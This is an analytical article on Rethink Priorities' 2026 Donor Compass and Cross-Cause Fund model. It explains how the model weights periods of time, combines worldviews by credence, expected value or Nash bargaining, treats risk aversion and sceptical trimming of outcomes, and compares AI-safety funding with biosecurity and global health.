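**moral weight × the sum over all periods of (value in the period × factor for the period)**

A factor of 1 counts a period in full, and a factor of 0 ignores it. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* applies this formula to the years of life that GiveWell's fund saves, which have a moral weight of 1:

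| Period | Value | Factor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | 11,706 | 1.00 | 11,706 |
| 5–10 years | 910 | 0.95 | 864.5 |
| 10–20 years | 325 | 0.85 | 276.25 |
| 20–100 years | 65 | 0.70 | 45.5 |
| 100–500 years | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 500+ years | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | 13,006 | | 12,892 |

The walkthrough prints 12,895, a trivial difference. Reduced disability and higher incomes bring GiveWell's total score to about 20,024.

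The walkthrough labels these values "lives saved", but they must be years of life, because 13,006 per $1 million works out to $77 each, close to the $83 cost of a healthy year through malaria nets. The model also seems to record all of a saved child's years in the period when the death is averted, since 90% of the total falls in the first five years. Spreading 60 years of life over the periods in which the child lives them would lower this part of the score by about a fifth.

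### One worldview with the whole budget

The first scenario in the walkthrough uses the factors in the table and the neutral risk profile. Animals have no weight, and the budget is $10 million. The funds that work on human problems score as follows:

| Fund | Score |
|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10^31 |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10^31 |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10^30 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 |
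| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 |

Sentinel Bio has the highest score, so it gets all $10 million. Nearly all of its score comes from the last period, where the model assigns it about 10^32 years of human life. If $100 million buys a basis point of risk reduction, $1 million cuts the risk by one in a million, so the future would have to contain about 10^38 years of life to produce that figure. This is roughly the size of Newberry's scenario in which humanity settles the Milky Way.

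The factor of 0.10 for the last period has no effect on the choice, because it would have to be about 2 × 10^-28 to bring that period's contribution down to GiveWell's total.

In the second scenario the budget rises to $100 million, and diminishing returns start to matter. Each fund has a multiplier that starts at 1 and falls as the fund receives money. At 0.5, another dollar does half as much good as the first. The model allocates the budget in steps, giving each step to the fund with the best marginal score and then recalculating. With steps of $10 million, the first goes to Sentinel Bio, the second goes to the nuclear fund, and later steps switch between the two. Sentinel Bio ends up with $60 million and the nuclear fund with $40 million.

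Diminishing returns therefore spread the money across funds but not across causes in this scenario. The AI fund would receive a share once the multipliers of the two leading funds fell below about a tenth. GiveWell would receive money only once the multipliers of all three risk funds had fallen almost to zero.

### Combining worldviews that disagree

A donor who is unsure which worldview is right needs an aggregation method, a rule for turning several sets of scores into one allocation. The walkthrough shows how much the allocation depends on this rule by assigning 20% credence to the worldview from the first scenario and 80% to a sceptical one, which has the same moral weights but largely ignores the most favourable 2.5% of outcomes. Under the sceptical worldview, GiveWell scores highest and Sentinel Bio's score is negative.

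Credence-weighted aggregation gives each worldview a share of the budget equal to its credence. Of $10 million, $8 million goes to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio.

Another method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages each fund's scores across the worldviews and gives the money to the fund with the highest average:

| Fund | First worldview (20%) | Sceptical worldview (80%) | Weighted average |
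|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 | 1.8 × 10^30 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 | 19,842 |

Sentinel Bio now gets all $10 million, although the donor has only 20% credence in the worldview that favours it. Rethink Priorities attributes this to that worldview's scores of around 10^31, which overwhelm the sceptical worldview's scores of around 10^4. Its claim that the other 80% therefore makes no practical difference is not quite right, because the sceptical worldview also gives Sentinel Bio a huge negative score. If the donor's credence in the first worldview fell below about 4.4%, Sentinel Bio's average score would be negative and GiveWell would get everything. A small change in credence can therefore move the whole budget from one fund to the other.

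Averaging scores also assumes that a unit of value means the same thing in every worldview. Credence-weighted aggregation avoids that assumption by using only each worldview's ranking of the funds, but this ignores how much is at stake. Two worldviews with equal credence determine equal shares of the budget, even if the funds are nearly equal in value under one and very far apart under the other.

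### Nash bargaining

Rethink Priorities prefers methods based on bargaining. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* compares them to a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral theories negotiate a fair split. The best known is Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash. It starts from what each delegate would get if the talks failed, and measures how much better each would do under a proposed deal. With two delegates, it chooses the deal with the largest value of

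**(first delegate's gain)^(first credence) × (second delegate's gain)^(second credence)**

A delegate cannot win the budget just by having huge scores. Multiplying all of its scores by a trillion multiplies the result for every possible deal by the same amount, so the choice stays the same.

Bargaining can also find compromises. Suppose two worldviews have equal credence. On the first, only fund A and fund C do any good, and on the second, only fund B and fund C do. Both rate C at 70% of the value of their favourite, and nobody gets anything if the talks fail:

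| Allocation | First delegate's gain | Second delegate's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half to A, half to B | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Everything to C | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Credence-weighted aggregation gives the first row, because each worldview's half goes to its favourite. Nash bargaining gives the second, which both delegates prefer.

If there were no fund C and the credences were 80% and 20%, Nash bargaining would divide the money 80/20. In the walkthrough's example, where one worldview treats the other's favourite fund as harmful, the split depends on what happens if talks fail, which can matter as much as the choice of method. If nobody would spend anything, the sceptical delegate would reject any deal that gave Sentinel Bio more than a negligible sum. If each delegate would spend their own share, the 80/20 split would stand, since any change would make one of them worse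 off.

Rethink Priorities gives each method a credence, runs them all, and averages the allocations. It advises against giving any method a credence above 50%. A donor who split their credence equally between the two methods in the walkthrough would give Sentinel Bio 60% of the money, the average of 20% and 100%. Averaging limits the damage from choosing the wrong method, but someone still has to choose averaging as the rule for combining them.

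Open Philanthropy developed a different answer, called worldview diversification, in which it divides its capital among several worldviews and aims to spend each part as well as possible by that worldview's standards. It planned to give up a single benchmark for all its grants. The approach resembles credence-weighted aggregation, except that Open Philanthropy sets the size of each part by judgement rather than calculating it from stated credences. Neither approach requires converting a hen's suffering into human lives to set the shares. But dividing the money this way can mean missing a compromise like fund C unless the people in charge of each part agree to trade. The Rethink Priorities model scores every fund under every worldview, so a bargaining method can find such a compromise automatically.

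### What changed between May and November

The walkthrough uses data from March 2026 and steps of $10 million. The fund's actual allocation assumes a budget of $200 million and uses steps of $2 million. By November 2026, Rethink Priorities had also changed several parts of the launch model:

| | Launch version, May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit with a weight of 1 | A year of human life | A human year lived with disability |
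| Effects over time | One factor per period | A wash-out factor and a cluelessness factor per period |
| Animals | One moral weight per species | A probability that the species matters morally, and a weight if it does |
| AI's effect on other work | A discount on funds outside AI safety, set at 40% | A multiplier for each fund, with extinction risk modelled separately |
| Aggregation methods | Nine | Six |

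The new unit does not by itself affect the allocation. The walkthrough gives a year of life a weight of 1 and a year of disability a weight of 0.8. In the new unit, these become 1.25 and 1, which raises every score by a quarter without changing the ranking.

Separating the two factors for time matters more. Wash-out means that a fund's effects fade, or that the future turns out smaller than expected. Cluelessness means having no non-arbitrary basis for judging whether those effects are good or bad overall. The launch version used a single factor for wash-out, cluelessness, and worldviews that give no weight to people who do not yet exist. Duffy acknowledged that it did not separate these ideas well. The November version has a separate moral weight for years lived by people born later, so a donor can now reject one of these ideas and accept another.

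The change to animal weights helps donors who dislike risk. Suppose a chicken has a 50% chance of suffering as much as a human and a 50% chance of feeling nothing. On average, helping it is worth as much as helping a chicken that certainly suffers half as much as a human. A single moral weight of 0.5 would apply to both chickens, so it leaves out the risk that helping the first one achieves nothing.

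### The weight on the distant future

When the fund launched, Clara Torres Latorre asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether the results depended on whether the period after 500 years had a weight of zero or any other number. Duffy agreed that they could. The launch version reduced this sensitivity by using 14 worldviews, five of which, with 30% of the credence, ignored all effects more than 100 years away. Risk aversion can also offset a positive weight. A highly risk-averse person who gives the last period a weight of only 1% might still avoid a fund with a substantial chance of raising extinction risk, because the harm would be permanent.

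The estimates for catastrophic-risk funds assume a time of perils. Duffy called this a weakness and hoped to add futures in which the risk stays constant or rises again. Adding them would probably not change the result for a risk-neutral donor. Even with a 1% chance of a time of perils, Sentinel Bio's score would be more than 10^24 times GiveWell's. The allocation depends far more on the credence given to worldviews that exclude the distant future.

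### The recommended split

Animal welfare received the largest share at launch. Chris Leong, who questioned the allocation on the forum, put animal welfare's share at 46%, and Marcus Davis, the head of Rethink Priorities, did not dispute the number in his reply. Another commenter put the EA Animal Welfare Fund's share at 13%. In August, a third commenter wrote that animal welfare was getting 2.5 times as much as human welfare, and that about a third of the money was going to what they called AI risk. If animal welfare still had 46%, global health would have about 18%, leaving about 36% for all the catastrophic-risk funds combined.

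Rethink Priorities attributes the large animal share to the number of animals, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than a change in extinction risk. The share also depends on how the model combines worldviews. In another scenario from the walkthrough, a worldview that gives animals substantial weight has 40% of the credence. With credence-weighted aggregation, animal funds receive 40% of the $100 million budget, and would still receive that share if their campaigns were twice as effective.

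The simple version of the Donor Compass may not have a suitable option for donors who give animals only a little weight. Apart from "Only humans matter", its lowest option counts a shrimp's welfare at 0.1% of a human's. Grilo pointed out that weighting animals by their number of neurons would put a shrimp at about a millionth of a human, a thousand times lower. Davis replied that the quiz was a simplification and that the advanced version accepts any weight.

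Rethink Priorities warns against reading its allocation as correct to the nearest percentage point and says that many similar splits are probably just as defensible. On the home page of its *Cross-Cause Fund*, it says it is less confident in the division among the catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest. It promised a detailed sensitivity analysis when the fund launched and was still preparing one in November. Without that analysis, donors cannot tell how much a modest change in the credences would alter the animal share. They can test their own assumptions in the Donor Compass, but that takes much more work than reading a table.

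In its first payout, the fund distributed more than $700,000 according to the recommended split, as Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund*. That is less than half of one $2 million step in an allocation designed for $200 million. The best use of $700,000 may be quite different from the best use of $200 million, because the later steps go to funds that become attractive only after others have received money. Rethink Priorities answers that each gift is part of a "megadonor" who has to consider the larger total. This is a good reason to use the $200 million split if the fund will eventually grow to that size, or if other donors supply the rest in similar proportions. Otherwise, the fund is spreading its money more widely than its own model would support for the smaller sum.

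### Who chooses the inputs

Nick Laing, a commenter on the launch post, called the work impressive but argued that a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices needed a more balanced team, especially now that donors' money depended on the results. He had asked the AI model Claude to rank the researchers' interests from their previous work. By that ranking, half the team had been strong advocates for animal welfare, and none had a special interest in global health. Two had been deeply involved in Rethink Priorities' research on animal moral weights.

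Davis answered that no organisation in effective altruism was unbiased, including Rethink Priorities, and that this was why Rethink Priorities published its assumptions. He said Laing had not listed the main contributors. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had started out as a global health researcher, and Davis had founded a global health charity and managed an animal welfare fund. Global health staff had also commented on the assumptions. In Davis's experience, people from each cause suspected Rethink Priorities of favouring the others. He asked critics to identify specific inputs they thought were wrong.

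Laing had taken the names from the Worldview Investigations Team's page, which the fund's website linked to. His assumption was reasonable, since Rethink Priorities says the project team comes mostly from that team and its Interdisciplinary Research Team. Laing replied that excellent researchers can reach opposite conclusions from different starting points, citing the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman. He also thought balance mattered more because no other group was doing this work. Davis agreed that he would like to see rival models, and apologised for times when Rethink Priorities had seemed closed to criticism.

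Davis's request for specific objections works well for inputs like the number of hens helped per dollar. Grilo's questions about that estimate led Duffy to find and correct an error in its published range, which should have been 3.6 to 29 hens, not 3.6 to 22. The request works less well for credences in moral views, because no evidence can show them to be wrong, so they depend on who is asked. One commenter said the default credence of 60% in consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, was far above their own. A second team could run the same model with its own credences to see how much of the allocation depends on the people who set the inputs.

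## What changes when very unlikely outcomes are given less weight?

A donor who always maximises expected value will sometimes give up an almost certain benefit for a tiny chance of a huge one. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a 2023 study by Laura Duffy, starts with a choice between two options. Option A has a 99% chance of saving 10 people, and option B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200. B has the higher expected value, at 12 lives against 9.9. Duffy then changes option B to a 1 in 100 billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion people. Its expected value is still 12 lives, so a donor who maximises expected value should still choose it, even though it will almost certainly save nobody.

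### Fanaticism

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if following it means giving up any certain benefit, however large, for a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. Maximizing expected value is fanatical because doubling a benefit makes up for halving its probability, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any odds above zero. In the standard example, Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to have magical powers and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for your wallet today. If you give the claim any chance of being true, a large enough promised reward makes handing over the wallet the choice with the higher expected value. The same problem arises for causes outside the far future. Rethink Priorities points out that insects and shrimp are so numerous that even a small chance that they are sentient could make helping them outrank helping people.

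The main argument for accepting fanaticism is that avoiding it also has strange consequences. Suppose a donor can save ten people for certain, and someone offers to double that number in exchange for cutting the chance of success by a hundredth, to 99%. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one, which doubles the number again and cuts the remaining chance by a hundredth. After 1,000 trades, the donor has a 1 in 23,000 chance of saving more people than could ever live. To avoid this gamble, the donor has to refuse at least one trade that doubles the benefit and only slightly lowers the chance of success.

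Expected value is also a good guide to the total result of many independent bets. If a million donors faced Duffy's original choice and all chose B, they would almost certainly save about 12 million people, compared with 9.9 million if they all chose A. But donors would need about 100 billion independent bets at the longer odds to expect a single success, and they cannot repeat a bet on whether humanity goes extinct.

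Clatterbuck argues against fanaticism on the grounds that nobody can reliably tell one tiny probability from another. Some moral theories also rule out adding up small chances across many people. Under contractualism, for example, donors must be able to justify their choice to each person affected. Rethink Priorities concludes that contractualism favours the surest global health programmes over work on existential risk.

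Many projects to reduce existential risk have much better odds than Pascal's mugger offers. A $100 million project that cuts the risk by one basis point has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. Workers demand extra pay to accept risks of about that size. A donor can therefore refuse the mugger and still fund the project.

### Three kinds of risk aversion

Duffy and her colleague Hayley Clatterbuck distinguish three attitudes that people often lump together as risk aversion:

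- **Avoiding the worst.** The donor gives extra weight to the worst ways the world could turn out.
- **Making a difference.** The donor dislikes spending money that achieves nothing or does harm, however the world turns out.
- **Avoiding unknown probabilities.** The donor prefers projects whose chances of success are well understood. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

A formula from the philosopher Lara Buchak, called risk-weighted expected utility, can represent either of the first two attitudes. For a choice with two possible outcomes, it is

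**risk-weighted value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)**

Here p is the probability of the better outcome and r(p) is the weight the donor gives that outcome. If r(p) equals p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A risk-averse donor might use p², which treats a 50% chance as if it were 25%. With more than two outcomes, the formula adds a similar term for each step up from one outcome to the next better one.

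Suppose the world is worth 100 units if humanity survives and 0 if it goes extinct, and the chance of survival is 90%. A health project adds 1 unit whatever happens. A risk project raises the chance of survival to 91%, which also adds 1 unit in expectation. With r(p) = p², the two attitudes disagree about which is better:

| | Value of the health project | Value of the risk project |
|---|---|---|
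| Expected value | 1 | 1 |
| Avoiding the worst | 1 | 1.81 |
| Making a difference | 1 | 0.01 |

A donor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes applies the formula to the whole world. Without either project, the world is worth 0.9² × 100, or 81 units. The health project raises this to 82 and the risk project to 82.81. A donor who wants to make a difference applies the formula only to the change a project makes. The risk project has a 1% chance of changing the outcome by 100 units, so it is worth 0.01² × 100, or 0.01 units.

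A donor who wants to avoid the worst will not always favour risk reduction. If the chance of survival were only 40%, raising it to 41% would add 0.81 units, less than the health project, because survival would then be a lucky outcome, which this donor gives less weight. Clatterbuck adds that extinction may not be the worst outcome. Humanity could survive for a very long time under a miserable dictatorship, or with far more factory farming than today, so a donor who fears the worst may care more about how humanity survives than about preventing extinction.

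Duffy illustrates ambiguity aversion with a third option, which has an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and a 1% chance of causing 1,800 deaths. The expected value is 18 lives saved. If the chance of causing deaths were really 2%, the expected value would be zero. An ambiguity-averse donor gives extra weight to the less favourable plausible estimates, and so may reject a project that looks good on average.

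These attitudes can also change how many charities a donor supports. A donor who maximises expected value gives everything to the best charity until returns diminish. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* argues that aversion to risk or ambiguity can be a good reason to divide the money. Suppose two charities each have an independent 50% chance of success, and a successful charity provides 20 meals with the full donation or 10 with half. Giving everything to one is worth 0.5² × 20, or 5 meals, to a donor who squares probabilities. Splitting the money raises the chance of at least 10 meals to 75% but lowers the chance of 20 to 25%, so it is worth 0.75² × 10 + 0.25² × 10, or 6.25 meals.

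### Duffy's results by cause

Duffy applied these attitudes to nets, animal campaigns and hypothetical existential risk projects. The "risky" projects have higher expected value than the "conservative" ones, but are less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Duffy assessed each type twice, once with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and once with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

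The table shows powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value per $1,000, and a score of −3 means a comparable amount of harm. Only scores in the same column are comparable, because the units differ between columns. The risk-averse columns show moderate aversion, and the last two add strong ambiguity aversion:

| Project | Expected value | Making a difference | Avoiding the worst | Changing the risk, with ambiguity aversion | Avoiding the worst, with ambiguity aversion |
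|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long effects | 5 | −5 | 4 | −5 | −4 |
| Conservative, long effects | 4 | −3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky, shorter effects | 3 | −3 | 2 | −3 | −2 |
| Conservative, shorter effects | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Reducing ammonia in shrimp farms | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every existential risk project becomes worse than doing nothing for a donor who wants to make a difference, if the donor gives less weight to rare successes and more weight to rare failures. For example, squaring the chance of success turns 1% into 0.01%. Squaring the chance of avoiding a backfire turns 99.5% into about 99%, so a 0.5% chance of backfire counts as about 1%.

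Much milder aversion to unlikely outcomes has the same effect. A donor who maximises expected value would choose a gamble to save 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain if the gamble's chance of success were above 1%. Duffy found that a donor who required a 3% chance before taking that gamble would reject all the existential risk projects she modelled. Many ordinary people would probably require more than 3%.

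In the fourth results column, lowering the probability of a catastrophe counts as an achievement, even if no catastrophe would have happened. Conservative projects then keep their high scores under strong ambiguity aversion, but risky ones are still rated as harmful. A low chance of backfire can therefore matter more than a high expected value when comparing existential risk projects.

When the model gives more weight to avoiding the worst outcomes, all four existential risk projects score one power of ten lower than under expected value, while nets score the same. The results therefore do not show that this attitude strengthens the case for risk work over nets. Rounding could hide a small change for nets in either direction, but not a large gain for risk work. Cage-free campaigns do better, because Duffy counts the suffering of billions of caged hens among the bad states of the world.

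Cage-free campaigns still do well under almost every risk attitude she tested, and become harmful only at the highest level of one kind of difference-making risk aversion. But their large advantage over nets depends on Rethink Priorities' high estimates of hens' capacity for welfare. Risk aversion also changes rankings within global health. A campaign for road safety laws with a 24% chance of success has about the same expected value as nets, but loses at least half its relative value under low to moderate aversion to making no difference.

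When donors want to make a difference themselves, the value they place on the same work can depend on how many of them fund it, even though it should not. In the earlier example, suppose ten donors could each reduce extinction risk by one percentage point and together eliminate the 10% risk. Each would value their own contribution at 0.01 units, for a total of 0.1. A single donor funding all ten projects would value the same work at 0.1² × 100, or 1 unit. Clatterbuck says she has become less inclined towards the attitude of wanting to make a difference.

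In a post on its own decisions, Rethink Priorities says it will keep calculating ordinary expected value rather than replace it with any one of these rules. It thinks this usually gives the same result as a version that rounds very small probabilities down to zero. It will also check which options do well under risk-averse rules.

### Removing the most favourable outcomes

The 2026 Rethink Priorities model launched with eight risk profiles. One of them, the "upside sceptical" profile, reduces the weight of a fund's best possible results. It ranks the simulated results from worst to best and gives full weight to everything up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, the weight falls quickly:

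**weight = e^(−3.07 × (percentile − 97.5))**

The weight is 22% at the 98th percentile and 1% at the 99th. It reaches zero by the 99.9th. The model then divides by the average weight, which raises the other results by about 2%. The effect on a benefit depends on how likely it is, assuming the project otherwise achieves nothing:

| Chance of the benefit | Share of its expected value that counts |
|---|---|
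| 10% | 80% |
| 5% | 58% |
| 2.5% | 13% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% or less | 0 |

In the third scenario of its walkthrough, Rethink Priorities applies this profile to a $10 million budget, leaving the moral weights and the value of the future unchanged:

| Fund | Expected value | Upside sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
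| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The AI fund's score also turns negative, and GiveWell gets the whole budget. GiveWell's score falls by only 1% because its best simulated results are not much better than its typical ones.

The scores may be negative because the profile removes rare successes but keeps rare disasters. This is more likely than Rethink Priorities' explanation, which is that the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful. If the profile removes nearly all of Sentinel Bio's gains, the two scores imply that those gains were originally about 23 times as large as the expected harm. The profile therefore gives a negative score to a fund that, by the model's estimates, does far more good than harm.

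An invented project shows how much depends on this asymmetry. It has a 1% chance of producing a benefit of 1 million units, a 0.5% chance of doing equal harm, and otherwise produces 10 units:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 5,010 |
| Trim gains only | −5,070 |
| Trim gains and losses equally | 37 |

Trimming only gains could make sense if estimates of large benefits result from error more often than estimates of large harms do. Analysts may overlook ways a project could fail, and high estimates often shrink when someone checks them. A donor might also think it worse to cause a disaster than to fail to prevent one.

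But if a future with 10^38 years of life is too speculative to count as a benefit of preventing extinction, it is also too speculative to count as a loss from causing it. Trimming gains and losses equally would remove much of the far future's influence on the estimate without making the fund look disastrous. Near-term benefits, such as preventing smaller pandemics, would then matter more. Trimming only the gains would require a separate argument for treating harms differently.

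In its methodology, Rethink Priorities describes the threshold as a judgment call and acknowledges that a different threshold would have produced different results. If the model gave full weight to outcomes up to the 99.9th percentile, a 1% chance of a benefit would keep about 90% of its value instead of 0.3%. By November 2026 the model had separated scepticism about extreme estimates from attitudes to risk, which is useful because a donor can distrust an estimate without being averse to risk.

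In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell rejects a proposal to rank programmes by a low estimate of their cost-effectiveness, such as the 20th percentile, and prefers to make sceptical adjustments to doubtful inputs. For instance, it plans to correct for insecticide-resistance data that it suspects are mostly noise. A 20th-percentile rule would penalise existential risk projects even more, since most would score zero or less.

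### Shrinking uncertain estimates

Donors can also distrust an estimate and still maximise expected value. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that donors should move uncertain estimates towards a prior. Dickens's 2016 spreadsheet did this.

Karnofsky compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's rating more. A beer-rating website adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. With that adjustment, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

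Dickens assumed that errors multiply, but Karnofsky's simplest version uses errors that add, and bell-shaped (normal) distributions. If the prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

**adjusted estimate = original estimate ÷ (1 + error²)**

The error is the standard deviation of the estimate's likely error, in the same units:

| Original estimate | Error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
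| 10 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

In the last two rows, the error grows with the estimate, so the larger claim is worth less after the adjustment. This is Karnofsky's answer to Pascal's mugging. A donor who assumed a fixed 99.99% chance that the mugger was lying would still give in to a large enough promise, because the expected payoff would be 0.01% of whatever the mugger promised. With the adjustment, the mugger becomes less persuasive by promising more without better evidence.

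The result depends on the shape of the prior. In Dickens's version, larger estimates remain larger after adjustment, so a large enough one can still rank above the alternatives. For example, if estimates are typically off by a factor of ten, an estimate of 10^30 times the prior median shrinks only to a million times the median. Toby Ord agreed with Karnofsky that raw estimates need adjusting, but replied that neither version of the prior fits cases like Pascal's mugging.

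A normal prior also gives any project less than a one-in-a-million chance of being more than five standard deviations better than average. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* sets out the opposing view that someone unsure of their model should avoid such extreme probabilities. This is a serious objection for existential risk, because some actions may matter far more than ordinary charity if humanity could have a vast future. A prior based on ordinary charity could rule those actions out before anyone looked at the evidence.

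Donors also have no agreed way to choose the prior. Karnofsky asks whether the prior for a deworming charity should be based on the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average of all altruistic spending, and nobody knows any of these averages. One commenter, David Barry, supposed that a charity that saved a life for every $100 it spent treating a parasitic disease would be in the top 5% of its field. The typical charity would then save a life for $260 if the middle 95% of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, and for $4,500 if they differed by a factor of 10,000.

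Karnofsky therefore preferred to make the adjustment by informal judgement rather than by formula. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, took a similar view. He accepted expected value as a goal but thought explicit calculations were often too hard to do well. But informal judgement is harder for outsiders to check, and Karnofsky admitted that it could become an excuse for believing what one wants.

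### Estimates about the distant future

If predictions become less reliable with time, donors should shrink estimates of distant effects more than estimates of near ones. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* (2023), David Bernard tried to measure how much more. He used eight randomised trials of development programmes, including cash transfers, deworming and psychotherapy, that had followed people for 5 to 20 years. He predicted the later results from earlier ones with a statistical method, then compared the predictions with the actual results.

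The squared error grew by about 0.0009 a year, in units based on the normal variation between people. The true effects of the programmes had a variance of 0.054, which he used as the spread of the prior. If the error keeps growing at that rate and the prior expects no effect, the weight on a prediction t years ahead is roughly

**weight = 1 ÷ (1 + t/62)**

The weight falls to 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168 years. The post's introduction still gives older figures of 1,600 and 18,000 years. With other assumptions about how error grows, Bernard found that the weight could take anywhere from 68 to 13,276 years to fall to 10%.

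This weighting greatly reduces the value of a long future in which nothing grows. A million years at today's population would count as only about 600 years. Cutting extinction risk by one basis point would then be worth about $40 billion, if a year of life is valued at what it costs to save one with bed nets. That is the same value as if extinction risk stayed at one in six per century. But the weight falls only in inverse proportion to time, so it can't offset the cubic growth in some models of space settlement, where the most distant years would still contribute the most value.

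The data cannot support precise conclusions over thousands of years. Even within 20 years, the measured growth in error was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The trials also measured outcomes such as income and health, and errors in predicting these may be weak evidence of whether preventing extinction has lasting effects. Bernard argues that his model can still represent survival as a stream of benefits in each future year.

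The assumption that the prior's spread stays constant is just as important. If the range of plausible effects widens as fast as the prediction error, estimates of distant effects need no more shrinking than estimates of near ones. They need more shrinking if the range narrows, perhaps because most actions eventually stop mattering.

Bernard also warns against counting the prior twice. A model of existential risk often already includes its builders' beliefs about what is plausible, so shrinking its output again may overcorrect. Donors who use the 2026 model face a similar problem if distrust of long-range predictions leads them both to lower the wash-out factors and to choose an upside-sceptical profile.

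## What do the models conclude about AI safety?

The models support existential risk work in general much more consistently than they support AI safety. Most of them rank some kind of risk work above malaria nets for a donor who counts a long future and maximises expected value. They disagree about whether AI is the best kind:

| Model | Date of inputs | AI work compared with other risk work |
|---|---|---|
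| Greaves and MacAskill | 2021 | 5,000 times as good as pandemic prevention |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | 2022 | 100 to 400 times worse than resilient foods, for the next dollar |
| 2023 model, small project on AI misuse | 2023 | 30 times as good as the biological project |
| 2023 model, small project on AI misalignment | 2023 | A fifth as good as the biological project |
| 2026 model, walkthrough | March 2026 | A tenth as good as biosecurity or nuclear work |

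The 2023 model's cost-effectiveness estimates for its two AI projects differ by a factor of more than 150, so estimates for different kinds of AI work can vary widely even within a single model.

### Why the AI fund scores below biosecurity

The 2026 model evaluates AI safety through one fund, which Longview Philanthropy runs for large donors. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025. It gave $11.1 million of this to 18 organisations working on research, engineering, field-building, communications and advocacy.

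Rethink Priorities works through seven allocations with data from 31 March 2026, and the AI fund receives nothing in any of them. One allocation divides $100 million with 70% credence in a risk-neutral worldview that counts the distant future. It gives $40 million to Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity fund, and $30 million each to the nuclear fund and GiveWell.

With the risk-neutral profile, the AI fund scores 1.10 × 10^30, about a tenth of Sentinel Bio's score. With the upside-sceptical profile, which gives little weight to a fund's best results, it scores −2.71 × 10^31, about 50 times as bad as Sentinel Bio's score.

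If the sceptical profile removes nearly all of a fund's gains but keeps its harms, the sceptical score is roughly the expected harm, and subtracting it from the neutral score gives the expected gain. In units of 10^30:

| Fund | Neutral score | Sceptical score | Implied gain | Implied harm | Harm as a share of gain plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 11.2 | −0.5 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 4% |
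| Longview's nuclear fund | 11.1 | −0.5 | 11.6 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.1 | −27.1 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 49% |

On this reading, the AI fund has the largest expected gain of the three, but the expected harm nearly cancels it. Its gain and harm together are about 4.5 times Sentinel Bio's. This may be because AI accounts for more of the extinction risk, or because each dollar changes more of that risk. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

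If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the last column is the chance that a project backfires when it has any effect. Changing only that chance for the AI fund has a large effect on the comparison:

| Chance of backfire for the AI fund | Its score relative to Sentinel Bio's |
|---|---|
| 51% | −0.1 |
| 49% | 0.1 |
| 40% | 1 |
| 30% | 2 |
| 10% | 4 |

The 2023 model used 30% for its large project on AI misalignment. With that figure, the AI fund would rank first of the three funds. Nobody can estimate the chance of backfire to within two percentage points, so the March scores are weak evidence that AI safety is worse than biosecurity, or even that AI safety does good on average.

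Sampling error could make the AI fund's score even less reliable. Rethink Priorities bases each fund's distribution on thousands to millions of simulations. If gains and harms were all the same size and 49% of them were harms, being reasonably sure that the average was positive would take about 10,000 simulations in which the fund made a difference. It would take more if a few results were much larger than the rest, as in the 2023 model.

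The chance of backfire may in fact be higher for AI. Rethink Priorities says that one bad action in policy work can damage related projects, and that this may matter most for AI, where several groups try to influence the same governments. The model doesn't fully capture this effect. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) says the organisation's private funds can support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects" because they report directly to donors. Nick Laing, who criticised the make-up of the Rethink Priorities team, noted that people still disagree about whether work on AI risk has done more good or harm so far.

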